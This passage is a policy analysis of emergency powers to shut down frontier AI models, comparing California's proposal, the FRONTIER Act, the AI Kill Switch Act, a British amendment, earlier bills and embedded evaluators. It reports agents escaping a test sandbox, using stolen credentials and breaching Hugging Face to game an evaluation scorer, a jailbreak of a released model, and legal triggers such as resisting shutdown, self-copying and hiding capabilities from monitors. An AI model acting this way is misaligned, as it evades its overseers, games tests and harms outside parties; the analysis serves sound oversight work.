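The developer would get the first chance to contain the problem. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when companies refuse to act. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes it more broadly, as covering a developer that "cannot or will not" contain the danger. The broader version makes more sense, because a company that had lost track of its own agents might be eager to cooperate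 and still need someone to order its cloud provider to cut them off.

The week of Newsom's visit shows why the evidence test matters. A communications failure had closed American airspace, and airlines, banks and several government agencies had suffered outages. Many people suspected an AI-assisted attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate failures connected with maintenance and technical changes. With the public frightened, an official who had a shutdown power could have been tempted to use it on suspicion alone. A requirement of compelling evidence would have made such a shutdown hard to defend in court.

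An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. Developers would get to court much earlier than the FRONTIER Act allows, so the state would need its evidence ready almost from the start. If a judge with no technical adviser doubted the evidence, the model could be back online within days, even if the danger had not passed.

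Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift a shutdown once the imminent danger is over. Developers and officials could easily disagree about when the danger has ended. A developer could argue that a fix like Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 ended the emergency, while an official might want to wait because the fix did not catch every case. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

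### Making the shutdown work

California would also require developers to write containment procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent technical bodies would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that an advanced model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The federal AI Kill Switch Act does not require such tests.

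The Government Operations Agency treats a complete shutdown as a last resort and accepts that models already running on independent servers would be difficult to disable. California has an advantage with models that a developer still controls, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there. A state order to the company could in practice take a model offline worldwide, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did.

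A developer could object that California was regulating business in the other 49 states. The US Supreme Court has allowed some state laws that affect business elsewhere. In 2023 it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. But that law governed only what Californians could buy, while an order to switch off a model for customers in Ohio would affect service outside the state. California might be able to stop a developer based elsewhere only from serving Californians.

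### When California could have the power

None of this is law yet. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. That is unlikely, because the old legislature's session ended on 30 November and all its pending bills died. The new one meets on 7 December for about two hours and then breaks until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

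By 1 December Newsom was planning an executive order instead, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The order would let agencies start the administrative work for bills that four lawmakers had drafted and that he thought could pass within months. An executive order can prepare staff and procedures but cannot create a power to shut down a private company's model.

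Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law" and to move quickly. Newsom favours a special session because the legislation could then take effect immediately. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent.

Until then, California has to use the courts. In the week of Newsom's announcement, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The lawsuit relies on the Hugging Face attack, which happened four months earlier.

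### The British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, mainly aims to protect the computer networks behind essential services. It brings large data centres under the existing network-security rules and lets the Secretary of State give regulated organisations directions to protect national security. Those directions suit a data centre that hackers have compromised, but are poorly suited to a secure one whose customer is running a dangerous model.

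The amendment would give the Secretary of State an emergency power over AI systems and the data centres that run them. Operators would have to have suitable equipment for carrying out an order and hold drills. They could appeal to the High Court.

No such power was in force at the start of December 2026, so ministers still depend on the Civil Contingencies Act. Emergency rules written during a crisis cannot supply equipment or trained staff in time, so the drills may be the most useful part of the amendment.

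Cutting electricity to a data centre could do more harm than the AI model, because the same building may serve hospitals and banks as well as an AI developer. Operators would therefore need a way to isolate one customer's machines. The amendment would not cover American data centres.

### Licensing and interruption

Many of the older proposals would have controlled models through licensing, which makes an activity unlawful until a regulator permits it. An emergency order interrupts an activity that was lawful until the order was issued. A slow licensing decision keeps the developer waiting, whereas a slow emergency order puts the public at risk because the model keeps running.

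Licensing also requires an earlier judgment, based on less evidence. According to a warning quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, precautions based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm. An emergency power allows the regulator to wait longer, provided that warning signs appear before the damage occurs.

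A regulator can use a licence to halt an activity quickly if it has the power to suspend the licence at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested something close to this in the US Senate in May 2023, when he proposed an agency that could license powerful AI systems and revoke those licences. Under American drug law, a company needs approval before it sells a new drug, and a separate power lets the health secretary suspend that approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard. Without such a power, withdrawing a licence may take months of notices and hearings.

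The activity that needs the licence also matters. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule requiring permission only before public release would not have prevented the attack. Requiring a licence for training or testing might have, but only if the regulator had noticed the weakness in the test environment when it examined the application.

### The proposals that contained an emergency power

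The clearest early example is Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government proposed in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. Section 17 would have let the responsible minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact system" or making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm.

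The minister could have issued an order without a court's permission. The company could have asked the Federal Court to review the order, and the minister could have filed the order there to make it enforceable like a judgment. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual, so an order could have rested on a much smaller danger than the FRONTIER Act or California's proposal requires. But section 17 covered using a system and offering it to others, so it did not clearly allow the minister to stop a training run.

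The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a more ambitious model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024, but no member of Congress introduced it. It would have created a new federal agency for frontier AI, sorted systems by how much concern they raised, and required permits for the more dangerous ones. It also included emergency powers to halt dangerous AI work. Because the agency would have issued the permits, it would have had specialists who already knew the developer's systems.

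### The proposals that did not

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework for an American AI law. They proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that the developers tested their models before release, managed risks and reported incidents. The body could also audit companies that applied for a licence. The framework's "safety brakes" were requirements to tell people when AI was making decisions about them and to give them a right to human review. The senators did not say whether the body could suspend a licence overnight.

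Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review safeguards on the most powerful models before their release, with a focus on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill had no separate procedure for stopping a model within days of a new danger coming to light.

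Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill would not require models to pass the tests. The department could report that a model was dangerous, but it could not order a cooperative developer to withdraw it.

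State senator Scott Wiener proposed California's SB 1047 in February 2024, and it passed both houses. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to implement "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown included stopping further training and stopping any copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. The developer's safety plan would also have had to describe when it would use this capability.

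SB 1047 would have ensured that AI models could be shut down, but it would have left that decision to the developer and given no official the authority to make it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a summary in a database of AI laws, lists annual audits, incident reports and a regulatory board, but the board could not have ordered a shutdown. If a developer broke the law, the attorney general could have sued and asked a judge for an injunction.

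| Proposal | Who decides | Speed | Review | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian government, AI and Data Act (2022) | Minister | Immediate order | Federal Court, afterwards | Died in January 2025 |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, framework (2023) | Licensing body | Before the activity | Left open | Never became law |
| Center for AI Policy, model bill (2024) | New federal agency | Immediate in an emergency | Federal courts | Never introduced |
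| Wiener, SB 1047 (2024) | Developer, or a judge if the state sues | As fast as the court | Appeal | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Romney and others, Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Commerce Department office | Before release | Ordinary court review | Died in January 2025 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department, testing only | Before release | Ordinary court review | Not law, expires in January 2027 |
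| Newsom administration, report (2026) | State officials | Immediate order | Court, with a possible injunction | Awaiting legislation |

### Why the earlier proposals failed

SB 1047 came closest to becoming law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed its shutdown requirement as one of three main targets of criticism, along with new liability for harm and a duty on cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a published model if its original developer might have to shut it down. Critics feared the bill would stifle innovation and "squash the open-source AI community", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

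Wiener answered that the duty applied only to models and copies under the developer's control. This met the objection about downloaded models, but it also meant that the shutdown duty did not cover other copies, which might be just as dangerous.

OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, not the states. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one. More than two years later, Congress has not given any official an emergency power over AI models.

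Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing the bill in September 2024. He thought that covering models according to their size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Wiener replied that the veto left the largest companies without binding restrictions. Newsom's objection about size was reasonable, but it was a reason to widen the bill or change its threshold, not to let developers train a very large model they could not turn off.

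After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group, with Li as one of its leaders. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which left out the shutdown requirement. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another leader of the group, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. In November 2026 he welcomed the new report for advancing the discussion on issues such as independent evaluation, but his comments did not endorse a power to shut down his company's models.

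Canada's bill was criticized mainly for reasons other than its cessation order. The government had left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether the law would apply to them. Civil-society groups complained that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also police it. In 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed types of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models, but the bill was still in committee when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and it lapsed along with the cessation order.

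The US federal licensing proposals never reached a vote in either chamber. Opponents argued that licences would protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams, from start-ups that cannot. Altman, who ran the leading AI company, strengthened this objection by asking for a licensing system at a Senate hearing in May 2023. IBM told the same hearing that government should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Blumenthal argued for acting early because Congress had waited too long with social media.

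The complaint about start-ups has less force against an emergency order, because a company has no duties to the regulator until its model becomes dangerous. But political abuse is a greater worry, since an official picks out one company and acts before a hearing. Wiener, who won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in November, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation once he is sworn in.

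## What an official would have to find before acting

An official with an emergency power must still establish that the legal conditions for using it are met. If a law allows a stop order only after somebody has died, the order cannot prevent the first death, however quickly the official issues it.

The trigger for acting can be harm that has already happened, such as a blackout that a model caused. It can be the model's conduct, such as resisting an instruction to shut down, whether or not it harms anyone. Or it can be a risk from the model's capabilities, such as an ability to help make a biological weapon, even if nobody has yet used that ability. Harm is usually the easiest to prove and capability risk the hardest, but an official who waits for harm cannot prevent it. The EU's interim measures instead require an apparent breach of the AI Act.

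### Catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary needs an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines only as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

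- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

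Some very costly events might not count. Property can be intangible, so destroying valuable data might qualify. A fall in share prices does not. A model that grounded flights for a day could cost airlines a lot of money in lost business without damaging anything they own.

The bill applies the word "imminent" to the risk rather than to the catastrophe, which makes the requirement less strict than it sounds. A risk can be present today even if the harm would come in two years. A Secretary who wanted to act early could rely on that reading. The developer would reply that the section is about emergency orders and that Congress cannot have meant it to cover every model that might one day do serious damage.

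### Covered incidents in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act combines harm and conduct. The Homeland Security Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of these:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
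- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of lost control include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

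Only the trigger about deaths and damage requires harm, and its thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. "Economic damages" would probably also include the airlines' lost business. The loss-of-control wording is broader still. AI coding agents sometimes change a program's tests so that it passes, which nobody wants them to do. Under a literal reading, one such episode at a customer's office could be a covered incident, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

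The bill is much narrower about when an official could act. It directs CISA to consider requiring that companies be able to slow a model down when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, but the Secretary could not order a slowdown until an incident had happened.

The incident must also occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because testers often try to get a model to resist shutdown or hide its abilities. If every successful attempt counted as an emergency, companies would have a reason to test less. The bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing".

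### How much evidence is enough

The table compares what officials would have to establish under the two bills, California's recommendations, and the systemic risk exception that regulators used in March 2023.

| Power | What the official must find | Must harm have occurred? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | No | Preliminary determination |
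| FRONTIER Act, final order | Imminent catastrophic risk | No | Written finding, with "adequate evidence" if there is a hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Only for the trigger about deaths and damage | The Secretary's determination |
| California's recommendations | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | No | Compelling evidence |
| Systemic risk exception for banks | Serious harm to the economy or financial stability without it | No | The Treasury Secretary's determination, after two boards recommend it |

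Federal purchasing rules also use the phrase "adequate evidence" as the standard for suspending a contractor suspected of fraud. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something has occurred. If judges borrowed that meaning, the standard would be fairly low. It would also suit section 8 poorly, because the purchasing rules concern past acts and section 8 requires a prediction.

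The bank-rescue laws set no numerical threshold for deaths or losses. The test for the systemic risk exception is "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", and the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power requires "unusual and exigent circumstances". In March 2023, officials did not have to show that a particular number of banks would fail. Congress made up for the loose wording by requiring several bodies to agree. The FRONTIER Act has a tighter definition but lets one person decide.

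California's grounds for closing Silicon Valley Bank that Friday were easier to check. The state's order cited inadequate liquidity and insolvency, and recorded that the bank had ended Thursday with a negative cash balance of about $958 million. The numbers in the FRONTIER Act are also specific, but an official would have to estimate them for an event that has not happened. Experts who agreed about what a model could do might still disagree about whether it would hurt 20 people or 2,000.

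Most of the evidence would be in the company's logs. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Homeland Security Secretary subpoena documents and testimony. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary no such power, so the preliminary determination might have to rest on whatever the company, an auditor or a victim had already disclosed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that it said "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). The evaluation used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model still in internal testing. According to OpenAI, as reported by Anadolu Agency, the models escaped the test environment's restrictions, used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They then got into Hugging Face's systems without any human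 directing the attack.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR published its *Brief independent investigation*, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

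Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* described the agents as looking for benchmark answers. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. On either account, the agents attacked a real company to do better on a test.

Lieu and Moran cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power, because it began in structured testing. The Secretary could argue that the testing exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the controlled environment, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of a test. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still pursuing the test's objective, and that the bill does not require "other structured testing" to be controlled.

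The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. The drafters could not have had this case in mind, which helps explain the poor fit. Congress could fix the problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

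Even after that change, OpenAI might not meet the bill's test of $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing in 2025, so OpenAI would fail the test if each new model counts as a separate technology. If the technology is ChatGPT as a whole, OpenAI would easily qualify. CISA could settle this in its rules, but if it counted each model separately, the newest and most capable models would always be exempt at first.

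The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk makes no exception for tests. The Secretary would have to find a material risk of injuring 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property, though the breach itself would not have to cause that much harm. The Secretary could probably make a preliminary determination on the grounds that agents that had just broken into one company might next have broken into a hospital or an electricity company. The order could be narrow, such as a ban on running offensive cyber tests until OpenAI had secured the test environment. Once OpenAI had done that, a final order would be much harder to justify.

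California's proposal covers a serious risk of losing control and requires no particular number of deaths, so the breach fits its wording well. But the state could intervene only if the company could not or would not act. Al Bayan gives major cyberattacks as an example of when the state might intervene. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after discovering on 20 July that they were probably responsible. California would therefore have had grounds for an order only before then, when nobody knew whose agents they were.

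### A jailbreak of a released model

The Commerce Department did not have to find a catastrophic risk when it restricted Fable 5 in June because of a reported jailbreak. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to, and the obvious argument would be that the model helped attackers with a cyber weapon. The bill does not define "cyber weapon". Code that exploits one flaw might count, but the Secretary would also have to show how it could lead to a disaster.

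Anthropic's best evidence was that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bill treats that evidence inconsistently. It covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could argue that anyone could get the same help from a competitor's model. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size), such as a textbook or website, so a competitor's model would not count. The drafters may have wanted to stop developers from citing one another's dangerous models as an excuse, but the first condition still allows that argument.

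The single-incident requirement could also prevent an official from acting. If 300 criminals used the same jailbreak to steal $5 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. A jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would meet the requirement much more easily, because one attack could injure more than 50 people.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed an order against Fable 5. Amazon's researchers were looking for weaknesses, which sounds like the structured testing that the bill excludes. If a criminal had used the same technique, the Secretary could have argued that the model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But a model that follows its user's instructions has not escaped control in the usual sense. Fable 5 was also three days old, so it would have had no revenue from the previous year.

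### A model that accelerates its developer's research

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and never releases it. By March, the model is helping the company's researchers do a year's work every month. It follows every instruction and has harmed nobody. An official might still worry that each model will help build a more capable one, and that the staff will soon be unable to check what they are building.

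The AI Kill Switch Act would not allow an order, because nothing in this story is a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but doing research quickly is not one of the three kinds of conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk. The Secretary could point out that the definition refers to an incident involving "a frontier model", which need not be the model that created the risk. On this reading, the company's use of today's model could be a catastrophic risk if it were likely to produce a successor that escaped control and killed people.

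That argument is plausible as a reading of the text, but it would be hard to prove. The Secretary would have to show that the successor was foreseeable, that it would probably be dangerous, and that the company's safeguards would not contain it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's comment on OpenAI's policy proposals, says that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. Without them, the Secretary would be relying mainly on theory and the opinions of people who had seen the model.

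The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. The Governor of California describes it as a model's ability to design its own successor "without human input". Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act reportedly concerns systems that help build new models with little human involvement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the broadest meaning, AI development "itself accelerated by AI", and says the company already sees early signs of it. The model in the thought experiment meets OpenAI's description, but it does not meet California's as long as researchers still choose the experiments, even if they approve hundreds of its suggestions a day without reading them closely.

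The disclosure and audit duties reportedly planned for the revised FRONTIER Act would give officials more information about a company like the one in the example, but no new grounds for stopping it. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not published the text by 26 November. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also recommends that companies share information about trends and risks in automated AI research, and that Congress require them to be open about how they manage those risks.

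California's report goes further and would have developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, as CalMatters reports. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI, which Al Bayan describes as a power to restrict the computing resources for automated research if they pose a catastrophic risk. The disclosures would at least let officials compare a company's figures over time. If the share of its computing power going to automated research rose from 10 to 60 percent in three months, an official could ask what had changed.

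Computing power is an imperfect measure, though, because a better model could do more research with less of it. A company might stay under a fixed limit while its progress accelerated. A lower limit would affect ordinary uses of AI in research, such as finding bugs in code or running routine experiments. California would also need to decide what counts as automated research, because engineers use the same coding assistants to build products and to train new models.

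### Broad and narrow triggers

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government "see a lot, but still only act on large events". The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the theft or alteration of them
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk
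- harm from a catastrophic risk.

Only the last requires anyone to have suffered harm. But none of them is enough for an emergency order unless the Secretary also finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could lose control of a model, report it properly and keep using the model because the likely damage was $200 million, too little to count as catastrophic.

The case for broader triggers is that small warnings may come too late or not at all. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. A model that had copied itself to other companies' servers might be impossible to stop by the time anyone could estimate the damage. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. But a power over deployment would not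 cover the research model in the thought experiment.

The objection to a broad trigger is that an official could use it against almost anyone. If a "present" risk is enough and the harm can be years away, every model with serious hacking or biological abilities might qualify all the time. The Secretary could then restrict the model of a developer the government disliked and leave a competitor's equally capable model alone. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, although the bill's auditors would have to do so.

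A narrow trigger gives companies more certainty about when the government can interfere, but it can also encourage them to work around it. To avoid the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could call more of its work structured testing. It might also look less carefully for signs that its models were hiding something, since finding them could lead to an order.

Much of the dispute depends on whether dangerous models give warning. If they usually misbehave in small ways before doing serious damage, triggers based on conduct would let officials act early on fairly solid evidence. If a capable model could behave well until it had a chance to escape, or if the danger came from people using an obedient model, officials would need a trigger based on capabilities. The breach of Hugging Face supports the view that small misbehavior usually comes first, but one case cannot show that it always will.

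Congress could allow milder orders on weaker evidence. After a loss of control, for example, the Secretary could require a developer to keep the model off the internet for a week, without first having to predict 50 casualties. A longer or complete shutdown would still need the full finding. The one-week order would have suited the Hugging Face breach, and a company wrongly given one would face a week of restricted use instead of 45 days offline. The order would not be available against the company in the thought experiment, which has had no incident to report.

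## Supervisors inside the firms

Bank examiners have usually seen much of the evidence before an emergency begins, but an AI regulator would have to ask for a company's logs, test results or internal messages during one. No government is known to have examiners inside an AI developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in private evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators.

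### What bank examiners can do

The Federal Reserve assigns each large bank a dedicated team of examiners, who follow it all year. At the largest banks, some of them work in the bank's offices. Examiners can see the bank's records and question its staff. A bank can show them documents covered by attorney-client privilege without losing that privilege in a later lawsuit.

Examiners rate the bank and send it written findings describing problems that its managers must fix. If the managers don't, supervisors can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, a private written agreement to fix the problems. They can also issue a cease-and-desist order and fine a bank that ignores it. When a bank faces serious losses, supervisors can issue a temporary order that takes effect before any hearing.

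Ratings and findings are confidential, and a bank may not publish them. This makes managers more willing to talk and prevents a bad rating from starting a run. Large banks pay fees towards the cost of supervision, but they don't choose their examiners. A senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

### Sixteen months at Silicon Valley Bank

Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also concluded that the Fed's supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". According to the Federal Reserve's summary, they did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and they did not do enough to get the problems they did identify fixed.

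| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, including weak stress tests and weak plans for raising cash |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's governance rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding that the bank's model of its interest-rate risk was unreliable |
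| March 2023 | Had 31 findings still open, about three times as many as at similar banks, when the bank failed |

In the sixteen months between the liquidity findings and the run, the supervisors never delivered the memorandum. They had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk as early as 2020, but issued no formal finding on them until rates had risen sharply.

The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly blamed a change in policy. Supervisors described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before drawing conclusions. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog calls this part of the review the most interesting but also "the most nebulous", because a shift in attitude is hard to document. It still matters for AI, because examiners who hesitated over a bank's cash forecasts, which they knew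 how to check, could easily hesitate longer over an AI model whose dangers are harder to measure.

### Four arrangements that people call embedding

Companies and politicians use "embedded" for arrangements that give outsiders very different amounts of access:

- **Pre-release testing.** Outsiders try out a finished or nearly finished model for a limited time.
- **Periodic audit.** Outsiders check documents and interview staff at intervals, then report on a particular period or safety plan.
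- **Continuous private access.** A private evaluator's staff work inside the company for months and see much of what employees see.
- **Resident officials.** Government employees work inside the company, can demand what they need and must report to their agency.

Only resident officials match the bank examiners. Pre-release testing resembles them least, because it examines the model and not the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the July Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't establish whether a company's monitoring software covers every place where its staff run the model. Apollo Research sells embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this argument, but the attack does support it.

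METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an example of periodic audit. For a 2025 report, METR had access to internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A later Anthropic report, from February 2026, relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including a survey of how staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The next report dated from August, and METR's *Updates* shows that METR published reviews of two of its chapters on 20 October and 5 November, so readers waited about two or three months for an outside opinion.

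### What CAISI and UK AISI see

The government institutes mostly do pre-release testing. In 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. That November, it and UK AISI published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported. They measured the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and found that jailbreaks could make it answer requests it should have refused.

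Taxpayers fund this testing, and because officials do it, the government gets the results directly. But officials can test only what the developer chooses to submit, which may include an unreleased model. The agreements also don't place officials inside the firm to watch training runs or read internal messages.

The American institute also tried using a private tester. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an agreement that let developers have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. This saved the government from building its own testing system, but developers could keep alarming results private.

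### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees can speak to them as they would to colleagues. The researchers are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture.

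Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Only METR has employee-level access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The article, a Reuters story, also says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

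METR says it takes no payment for its evaluation work, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it does not need Anthropic's money, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR also lacks a bank examiner's authority, which matters at least as much. It can publish a criticism, but it can't make Anthropic correct anything,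 and the announced terms don't require METR to tell the government.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI moved more cautiously. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

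- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a research laboratory, is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

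The assessors can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which is much more than pre-release testing involves, but each sees only what it has agreed with OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves team members and chooses which employees they may speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but finds the access "nothing like employee level". He adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, one of the first things a bank examiner would check.

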